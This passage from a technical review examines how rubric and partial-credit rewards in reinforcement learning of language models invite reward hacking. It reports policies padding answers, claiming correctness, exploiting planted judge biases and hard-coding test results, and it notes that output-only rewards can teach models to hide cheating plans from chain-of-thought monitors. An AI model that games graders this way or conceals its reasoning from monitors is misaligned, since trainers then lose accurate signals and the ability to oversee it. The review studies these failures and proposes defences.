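The instructions told the judge to credit an item with several parts only if the answer met all of them. Even so, the most common specific error, at 33 per cent, was to give credit when the answer supplied only one of two things an item required. The weak judge gave about seven times as many mistaken credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. The policy evidently produced more and more answers of a kind that judges already tended to misread, without needing to discover exotic tricks.

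*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which the policy earns credit by claiming that its answer is correct. Under the original grading, 4,096 responses from a trained model averaged 0.83. When the judge had to quote supporting text for each content item and give no credit for such claims alone, the average for the same responses fell to 0.42. Stricter instructions would probably lower honest responses' scores too, so some of the drop may not be due to hacking. The exploit also reduced the learning signal, because in 41 per cent of the groups all eight responses received full marks and the rubric could no longer distinguish between them.

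### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge doesn't help with faults that no rubric item covers. To look for these faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, with and without the rubric. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent.

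Since the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, the reversal comes from what they had to look for. The judges without a rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five general qualities and then overall:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
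| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions for these judges favored shorter answers. The judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. They also scored correctness by the number of errors, so an answer three times as long would tend to score lower even if its claims were just as reliable. A judge with a different view of what patients need might have valued completeness more. On HealthBench prompts, the original model's overall lead was also much smaller, 4.64 against 4.41.

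*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical study that compared ways of combining rubric items, provides independent support from three training runs. The study reports that two judges from different model families, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. The trained model's answers were four times as long. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt.

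Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 items from their medical rubrics by what the judge has to check. Items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent, and the rest fitted neither description. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric's author can list what a good answer contains but not every way an answer might mislead.

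During training, the share of rubric items the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for items that check whether an answer includes something, and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for items about errors and unwanted content. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any medical answer regardless of the case. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

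The way rubrics check correctness also weakens the penalty for errors. An item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" fails at the first false claim, so further false claims carry no extra penalty. If each claim has a 10 per cent chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 35 per cent chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has only a 4 per cent chance. Items of this type carried 3.6 per cent of the weight in these rubrics, so the twenty extra claims lower the average reward by about 0.011. With about 26 items in a rubric, meeting one more item of average weight raises the reward by about 0.038.

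Another measurement by Mahmoud and colleagues helps to explain why the answers grew longer. When they put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel gave its medical answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could therefore already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, but its prompt didn't normally show which points a given rubric contained. Writing a longer answer that mentions more points is one way to cover them.

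This account of the cause rests on correlations. For a given prompt, the model's answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contain more false claims (0.20) at checks where it met more inclusion items. But the proportion of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of inclusion items met (−0.01). The longer answers contained more errors because they made more claims, each about as reliable as before. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with a different balance of items, which would test the explanation directly.

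Their other limitations apply to both halves of the study. They trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also relied on a panel of language models to judge correctness. On about 3,200 items in each field that human experts had marked, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, no worse than the panel, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The experts had marked answers from older models not trained on these rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show how reliable the panel is on answers from models that have adapted to a judge.

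### Which biases a policy finds

Real judges have many biases at once, so it's hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting one known bias at a time. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

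A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the response has a particular feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.5. The four features were certain words, a kindly tone with phrases of blessing, a rigid three-part format, and praise of the response itself. Because the trainer knows both parts of the reward, it can tell whether a rise in reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

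Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of tasks, instruction following and medical conversation. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were the kindly tone in instruction following and the three-part format in medicine. Those features may have been too rare in the policy's responses for it to find them during training.

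A model trained with the clean medical judge improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench, but one trained with a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1.

The start of hacking varied a great deal. Wang and colleagues compared it with an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 updates, before any hacking had started. The ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means that successful responses have the feature more often.

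| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Update at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Kindly tone | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was more common among good responses. Wang and colleagues propose that the ordinary reward already reinforces such a feature along with the good response it appears in. The policy then produces the feature more often, and the bonus drives further increases. This is plausible, but the table has only six runs. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is overall, which probably affects how quickly the policy finds it.

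Once the policy had found a bias, it exploited that bias more slowly if the feature was harder to produce. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the feature rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 updates. The three-part format spread much more slowly. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66 per cent of the time and the other features at least 95 per cent of the time. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread.

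These results fit what happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Thorough answers are often good, and adding text is easy, so if a judge or rubric favours coverage, a policy should discover early that longer answers score well, and the exploit should spread quickly. Neither study tests that connection, though, and a planted bonus of 0.5 for a single word is a much cruder flaw than most real judges have.

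### Better judges and better items

The best-measured remedy is a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it kept the exploitation rate from rising and cut mistaken credits about sevenfold. Judges grading without a rubric also found a smaller loss of overall quality, which fell from 2.26 points to about 1 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the original model still won more often than the trained one in both fields.

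This remedy is expensive, because a trainer needs verdicts on every rollout and frontier models can cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. It is cheaper to replace the judge with a program where an item has a definite answer. Yu and colleagues hide the correct value from the model that extracts the answer. They also hide the image from the judge, so that it can't work out the answer itself and then credit a response that never states it. This targets the error of treating something implied as stated. In their audits, the two measures reduced false credit for failed responses without making the scores less accurate.

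Negative items, which penalise faults, would address the rubric's imbalance toward rewarding content. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues saw models fool the judge in instruction following by adding long self-evaluations, and proposed extra criteria against such tricks. Mahmoud and colleagues list negative items among the experiments still to run, so how much they help is unknown. Rewording existing items as penalties would have almost no effect, because GRPO gives nearly the same advantages either way, so the new items must check for faults the rubric currently ignores. Finding a false claim is harder for the judge than noticing that a topic appears, because it requires knowing the facts. A penalty for each false claim would deter further errors better than a single item that fails at the first one.

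*CARE* argues for updating rubrics during training because nobody can foresee every fault. If the policy exploits a badly worded item, the trainer rewrites it, and if the policy develops a bad habit that no item covers, the trainer adds a constraint. The argument is reasonable, but Mahmoud and colleagues also list online updates among the experiments still to run.

Updating also depends on noticing the hack. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for hacking by comparing early and late responses, without access to the clean score. On the six runs with hacking, its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 updates on average, and by 82 in the worst case. A simpler monitor, which read sampled responses and their reasoning at fixed intervals, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. However, each run contained only one planted bias, and real hacks may be harder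 to isolate.

### Removing items at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric as it is but score only part of it at a time. At each update, the trainer randomly removes a fraction $f$ of the items, always keeping at least three, and computes the weighted score from the rest. With $m_j = 1$ for the items it keeps and 0 for the others, the reward is

$$R_{\text{drop}}(y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j(y)}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

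All the rollouts for a prompt share the same selection, because scores based on different items wouldn't be comparable.

It isn't obvious why this should discourage hacking. Removing half the items means that a shortcut earns its reward only half the time, but the same is true of honest content. Yang and colleagues point to the noise that removal adds. If the trainer drops each item independently, the average advantage (before division by the standard deviation) shrinks by the factor $1-f$ for every rollout. Its variance for rollout $i$ is

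$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,\big(c_j(y_i) - \bar c_j\big)^2$$

where $\bar c_j$ is the share of the group that meets item $j$. Suppose one response leads its group by six points because of a single item, and another leads by six points spread evenly over six items. With $f = 0.5$, the variance is 9 for the first response and 1.5 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less reliable signal from a trick that satisfies one heavy item than from a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

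They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, they tested the models on other benchmarks and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent near update 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, averaged over updates 400 to 600.

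| Model size | Medicine: none removed | 30% | 50% | Science: none removed | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains are larger in science than in medicine. Dropout also reduced the share of items that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected, from 37.3 to 29.5 per cent for the largest model in science. That model's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the items removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

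Nearly all these results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues ran only one setting twice, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the items removed. It scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance, though the science gains of five to seven points are less likely to be.

The result also depends on how many rubric items are removed and which ones. In medicine, removing 60 per cent of the items gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining items no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Another method, which gives more weight to items on which the rollouts differ, scored lower still, at 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method concentrates the reward on the items the policy is learning to exploit.

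Dropout is weaker when rubric items repeat each other. If three items all reward clear organisation and the trainer drops each with probability 0.5, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping items with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the medical setting with two runs, and comparing the other pair of runs there shows a loss of 1.1 points.

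Dropout barely changed each model's best score during training. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a medical score of 31.2, higher than the average of 30.1 late in the dropout run, and in science the difference would have been ten points. Dropout is therefore most useful to trainers who can't tell when to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell without a panel. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt, sample responses $o$, and measure how much less probable those responses are when the policy doesn't see the rubric:

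$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right]$$

Here $|o|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The value is negative on average and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the value peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that the panel's score had begun to fall.

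Early stopping and dropout help mainly with judge errors. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' study also graded with rubrics, so the study provides little evidence about faults that no rubric item covers.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for those faults before training begins. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model writes a response that should earn full marks under the current rubric despite a serious defect. This attack succeeds if the judge gives the response full marks and a separate model confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the response's quality. Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the defective response no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other items are still sound. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but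 stops early after three consecutive rounds without a change.

In one example, a response to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the revised rubric also checks the location. In another example, a rubric item asks for a definition of convergence without saying what it should contain, so a wrong definition passes. Adding the correct meaning to the item fixes this.

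Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model gave the better response the higher score 70.1 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The best competing method reached 74.0 per cent and RubricArmor 77.1. The gain came from better items rather than longer lists, since the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items on one benchmark. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a response, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. Writing the response evidently helps because the other models can then check whether the loophole exists.

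RubricArmor's rubrics also led to better training, with the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies and five measures. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it came just behind the best competitor on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests (39.6 against 40.0), but ahead after correcting for response length (33.6 against 31.9), as we'd expect if its rubrics gave less reward for padding. The paper calls this indirect evidence about reward hacking, since it didn't measure an exploitation rate. A policy in training also makes far more attempts than a seven-round attack, so it may find loopholes that the attacker missed.

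### Rubrics compared with binary checks

Rubric scores are arguably easier to exploit than a binary check by a program, because a policy can gain undeserved credit one item at a time. Suppose an honest answer meets 20 of 26 items, and the judge has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly crediting each of the other six. The answer has a 47 per cent chance of getting at least one undeserved credit. If the reward required all 26 items, the judge would have to wrongly credit all six, which would happen about once in a million attempts.

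GRPO enlarges small differences in score, so an answer that wrongly gets credit for even one minor rubric item can receive a large advantage. Training can then reinforce whatever earned that credit, and the policy can learn to exploit the rubric one item at a time. A binary reward doesn't allow this gradual learning, because an answer that exploits only part of the check earns nothing.

The argument combines two factors that a trainer can change separately, partial credit and a fallible judge. Rewarding only answers that meet every rubric item removes the reward for partial exploits, but the same judge still decides whether each item is met. A unit-test pass rate replaces the judge with a program and still gives partial credit. Policies can also exploit binary checks run by a program, as some do by hard-coding test answers, and a hack that beats the whole check earns full reward at once.

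Mahmoud and colleagues' runs show that a less accurate judge leads to more mistaken credit, and Yu and colleagues' audits suggest that checking items with a program reduces it. Some argue that rewarding many items separately adds to the problem, but this hasn't been tested directly. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge but always used a weighted share of the items as the reward. Repeating He and colleagues' comparison of fractional and all-or-nothing rewards while measuring mistaken credit would show how much of the problem comes from partial credit and how much from the judge.

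## Whether partial credit puts pressure on intermediate reasoning

Pass rates, closeness scores and most rubric scores depend only on the final output, but they still put pressure on the reasoning trace. The model writes the output after the trace, so a trace that tends to lead to better outputs gets more reward.

### How a score on the output reaches the trace

Split a response $y$ into a trace $z$ and an output $a$. The probability of the response is then

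$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the policy gradient splits into an output term and a trace term:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x,z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

Many outputs could follow the same trace. Let $V(z)$ be their average score, and let $\bar V$ be the average over all traces for the prompt. Since subtracting a baseline changes nothing on average, the trace term equals

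$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(V(z) - \bar V)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big], \qquad V(z) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,z)}[R(x,a)]$$

Training therefore reinforces or discourages a trace in proportion to how far its expected score lies above or below the average. Under partial credit, $V(z)$ is the expected score after that trace, which reduces to the probability of full success when the reward is binary.

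Suppose the policy writes two traces equally often, and neither ever leads to a full success. Outputs score 0.6 on average after one trace and 0.2 after the other. The binary reward puts no pressure on either trace, because $V(z)$ is 0 for both. With partial credit, the multipliers are +0.2 and −0.2, so the model learns to reason more like the trace that leads to higher scores.

A graded score can also vary for reasons unrelated to the trace. The variance of the reward on a prompt splits into two parts:

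$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \operatorname{Var}_z\big(V(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid z)\big]$$

Only $\operatorname{Var}_z(V(z))$ reflects differences between traces. If a rubric rewards a friendly tone, and the model chooses the tone only when it writes the output, the rubric mainly adds to the other part of the variance. The rollouts then get different scores, so the group isn't degenerate, but the differences are noise for training the reasoning. A fall in the number of degenerate groups therefore doesn't show that the model is getting more feedback on its reasoning.

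### One score for many steps

The formula describes an average over many rollouts. In a single group, GRPO and RLOO give every token of a rollout the same advantage, whichever step earned the score.

A programming problem might ask for the fewest coins that add up to a given amount. Always taking the largest coin that fits works for most real currencies, but not for every set of coins. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, this method makes 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses two coins. A reliable method first works out the best answer for every smaller amount.

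Suppose two rollouts fail. In one trace, the model finds the counterexample and chooses the reliable method, but writes a loop that stops one step too early. In the other, the model assumes that taking the largest coin is always best.

| Trace | Pass rate | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable method, loop stops too early | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Largest coin first | 0.7 | 0 | +1 |

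When the reward is the pass rate, GRPO makes every token of the better trace less likely, including the counterexample, even though the trace's only mistake is the loop limit. It also makes the false assumption in the other trace more likely. So the misranking that Li and colleagues found among failed programs also affects the reasoning that produced them.

Sampling more rollouts solves part of the problem. If some attempts at the reliable method use the right loop limit and score 1, while others use the wrong limit and score 0.1, the model can learn the right limit from the difference. But the shortcut still has a higher average pass rate unless the reliable method passes every test in more than two thirds of its attempts.

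The number of rollouts needed to separate good steps from bad ones also grows with the length of the task. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, analyse tasks with $n$ intermediate results, each of which the model reaches with probability $p$ once it has the earlier results it needs. They calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimated gradient, which compares the gradient's average with its random variation. Leaving out constant factors, their results are:

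| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Binary, one score for the attempt | $p^{n/2}$ |
| Fraction of results reached, one score for the attempt | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Results newly reached in each turn | At least $1/\log n$ |

The last two rows need further conditions. With $p = 0.8$, going from 20 results to 40 divides the ratio by 9.3 under the binary reward but only by 1.4 under the fractional one.

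The fractional reward still becomes a noisier signal about each step as the number of steps grows, because all the steps share one total. If the results are independent, reaching one changes the score by $1/n$, while luck with the others typically changes it by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The effect of one step relative to this noise therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### Rewarding segments of the trace

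Fu and colleagues avoid the shared total by scoring segments of the attempt separately. In their method, progressive point matching, a language model can extract the important intermediate results from a reference solution. The trainer then counts how many of these results the attempt has reached by the end of each segment, and rewards the segment for the increase:

$$\hat r_t = \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$$

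Here $\phi(s)$ is the number of reference results reached in state $s$. If an attempt reaches two results in its first segment, none in the next and one in the last, the rewards are 2, 0 and 1. A partial-credit outcome reward would add these up and give the whole attempt a single score. Progressive point matching rewards each segment separately, so tokens in different segments can get different advantages.

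A correct solution may take a different route from the reference, so a solution that reaches the final answer gets credit for every result in the reference. As with pass rates, this makes the optimal policies the same as under a binary reward if some policy can succeed every time. Ng and colleagues' theorem on reward shaping doesn't provide this guarantee, because a failed attempt keeps its partial credit.

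On very hard mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues found that a binary reward produced no progress, while segment rewards improved the model's success rate when it had more tokens at test time. The method needs a reference solution for each problem, and its reward doesn't check whether every step is logically valid. Fu and colleagues chose this design because a valid step may bring the model no closer to the answer. But an unjustified jump to a useful result could also earn credit, unless the matching requires a derivation.

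### Method marks for steps in the output

Examiners often give method marks to a candidate who sets up a problem correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake. A grader can do the same without reading the trace if the rubric lists steps that must appear in the final output. For the earlier problem with 117 pairs of integers, the grader could give marks for factoring the expression, counting each family of solutions and removing the pair counted twice. A guess of 100 would then earn nothing, whereas it scored 0.87 under the closeness formula.

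Method marks affect the trace only if working out a derivation there makes the model more likely to show it in the output. Suppose the derivation is worth 0.4 of the total reward. On a hard problem, the model might show a correct derivation 95 per cent of the time if it has worked one out in the trace and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Working it out raises the expected reward by $0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.34$. On a familiar problem, the figures might be 95 and 90 per cent, so the gain would be only 0.02.

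Partial credit puts only weak pressure on intermediate reasoning when the model can easily write a derivation after it has the answer. For example, a model that has recalled the answer can write a textbook solution that leads to it and get every method mark.

Chen and colleagues write in their survey that rubrics used in training provide "process-level guidance". A rubric that grades only the output guides the trace only through $V(z)$, the trace's expected reward. Two traces that lead to the same outputs equally often therefore have the same $V(z)$, even if one is sound and the other is nonsense. If the judge also reads the trace, the reward becomes $R(x,z,a)$, a process reward given at the end, and can differ between the two traces.

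### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues' 2022 comparison of outcome and process feedback shows how much faulty reasoning a check on the answer can miss. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K word problems. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and they then trained it on solutions with the right final answer. For comparison, they trained another version to imitate solutions written by people.

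For each trained model, human raters checked the steps in solutions to 200 problems that it had answered correctly. The trace error is the percentage of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | 20.2 | 12.1 |

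The models in the first two rows gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one trained on final answers reached more of its right answers through faulty steps. These percentages are noisy. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 if both raters had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7 if one rater's objection were enough.

The last row suggests that the reward mostly left existing faulty reasoning in place rather than introducing new errors. When the model had first imitated sound solutions, training on final answers barely changed the trace error. The formula for $V(z)$ would predict this, since a wrong step that never affects the answer doesn't lower the probability of success.

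Uesato and colleagues also replaced the answer check with a learned reward model, which read each solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was right. They trained the policy on the solution with the highest estimate. Among models that hadn't imitated the human solutions, the trace error fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent and the final-answer error from 16.6 to 13.8. (These figures are lower than those in the table partly because a reward model also chose the best of 96 solutions at test time.)

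The reward model was trained only on labels for final answers, yet its estimates agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with those labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. The comparison changes the score from binary to graded, but it also adds the reasoning to the grader's input, so we can't tell which change helped.

### Penalising unjustified leaps

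*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a blatant kind of faulty reasoning called a miracle step, in which the model writes down a correct result that nothing before it supports. In one example, a problem asks for every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the right pair without deriving it and checks it for a single number.

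One explanation is that the model had memorised the answer. To test whether it could reach answers without reasoning, Mang and colleagues made it give only a final answer and looked at its 64 leading candidates. These included the correct answer for 33 to 73 per cent of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83 per cent of problems where the model had used a miracle step, and for 63 per cent where its solution was flawed in other ways. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor but note that the evidence is only correlational.

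To address this, Mang and colleagues based the reward on the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as linking steps explicitly or checking that a division is allowed. It also scored a set of example solutions from 0 to 10. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict these scores and used its predictions as the reward. In separate runs with the same settings, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with this reward and with a binary reward for the final answer.

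To measure the results, Gemini checked the reasoning in solutions with the right answer. The table shows how many had each kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Binary answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent, but harmless errors rose. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to the longer, more detailed solutions that the rubric encouraged, which is plausible because each extra step is another chance to make an error.

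They also measured the share of problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning. This share rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. The share with at least one right answer, whatever the reasoning, rose from 57.9 to 83.9 per cent, so the rubric reward made the model better at finding answers as well as at justifying them. The size of the gain in sound solutions is uncertain, because a problem counts as solved if Gemini mistakenly approves just one of the 1,024 attempts.

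Gemini was also used in both the reward and the evaluation, which could favour the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement (an F1 of 0.90) and no preference for that model's solutions.

The reward model was less reliable. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2 per cent had faulty reasoning, but so did 17.6 per cent of those it gave full marks. A policy could therefore learn to write flawed solutions that the reward model accepts. Mang and colleagues argue that the policy wasn't just padding its solutions, because longer ones were less likely to pass Gemini's check (a correlation of −0.24). That doesn't rule out padding, because the policy learns from the reward model, not Gemini, and the reward model could still give longer solutions higher scores.

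The experiment shows that a reward based on the reasoning can improve it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because only the rubric grader reads the reasoning. A fairer test would use that grader in both runs. One run would give a reward of 1 to solutions that score 10 and 0 to all others, and the other would use the full scale.

### Scoring the trace by what it predicts

A reward can also depend on the trace without judging its logic. In Shen, Xu and colleagues' *BOW* (2025), the policy reads a passage and writes a trace about which word might come next. A second language model, which receives no further training, sees only this trace and predicts the word. The reward is the probability it gives to the word that actually came next:

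$$r(z) = P_{\text{scorer}}(w^\ast \mid z)$$

A trace that narrows the possibilities without identifying the word can earn partial credit. The scorer doesn't receive the passage separately, so the trace must contain whatever information the scorer needs.

Shen and colleagues wanted traces that describe all the plausible words instead of arguing for one. In a passage about a woman who works in a hospital, for example, both "nurse" and "doctor" might fit. The formula doesn't reward this breadth. Suppose "nurse" comes next 55 per cent of the time in such passages and "doctor" 45 per cent. A trace that leads the scorer to predict exactly these probabilities earns $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$ on average, while one that makes the scorer certain of "nurse" earns 0.55.

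During training, the model did sometimes write traces that listed only a few candidates or dressed up its favourite word in longer prose. Shen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving the scorer's prediction away from the one it makes when it reads the passage:

$$0.1 \times \lVert P_{\text{scorer}}(\cdot \mid z) - P_{\text{scorer}}(\cdot \mid x)\rVert_1$$

If the scorer gives the true probabilities when it reads the passage, naming only "nurse" now earns $0.55 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.46$, and the broader trace earns more. With a 70 to 30 split, naming only the more likely word would still earn more, at 0.64 compared with 0.58. In human evaluations, the penalty led to broader traces, while the version without it was more likely to name a specific word.

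The study also includes a binary baseline, in which the policy guesses one word and earns 1 only if that word is correct. Another baseline rewards the trace for raising the log-probability of the true word under a scorer that is also given the passage. The table shows the trained models' average scores on ten reasoning benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
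| None (original model) | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| Binary | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| Graded, scorer sees passage and trace | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Graded, scorer sees only the trace | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Graded, only the trace, with penalty | 70.8 | 67.4 |

Models trained with either graded reward without the penalty scored at least three points higher than the one trained with the binary reward, mostly because binary training made the original model worse and graded training didn't. Hiding the passage from the scorer made much less difference. The finer score could therefore explain the gain, but the policy in the binary baseline also had to give a single word instead of a description. The benchmarks also measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning behind those answers became sounder.

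No study appears to vary only how finely an outcome reward is graded and measure the effect on the quality of the reasoning traces. Such a study could take fairly little work for code, where a trainer could compare traces from existing runs that used binary rewards with traces from runs that used pass-rate rewards.

### Whether traces stay readable

A trace can be useful to people even when its reasoning is bad. If a model writes that it plans to hard-code the expected test results, someone monitoring the trace can catch the plan. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this property monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning may be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, but that researchers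 worry changes in training could make it less effective.

Grading the reasoning trace is risky because a model penalized for stating a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without stating it. In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

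Keeping graders from reading the reasoning traces takes some care. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses how graders came to read the traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the mistake hadn't damaged monitorability. That is reassuring about those training runs, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a trainer graded traces deliberately and throughout training.

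Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't remove the pressure on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al.) found that rewards based on outputs alone can make traces less informative to a monitor. This could happen because the reward for an output also reinforces the trace that led to it. Suppose a rubric deducts 0.3 from an output that admits to hard-coding the tests. If the model admits this in half its outputs after a trace that openly plans the hard-coding, but in only a tenth after a trace that doesn't mention it, the second kind of trace earns 0.12 more on average. Training then favours that kind of trace, even though the grader sees neither.

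Partial credit isn't necessarily worse than a binary reward here. If an otherwise perfect response lost its whole reward because of the admission, the difference would be 0.4 instead of 0.12. A plain pass rate wouldn't penalise the admission at all, because unit tests don't evaluate what the model writes about its code. The pressure to leave out the admission comes from what the grader examines, though the size of the deduction affects how strong that pressure is.

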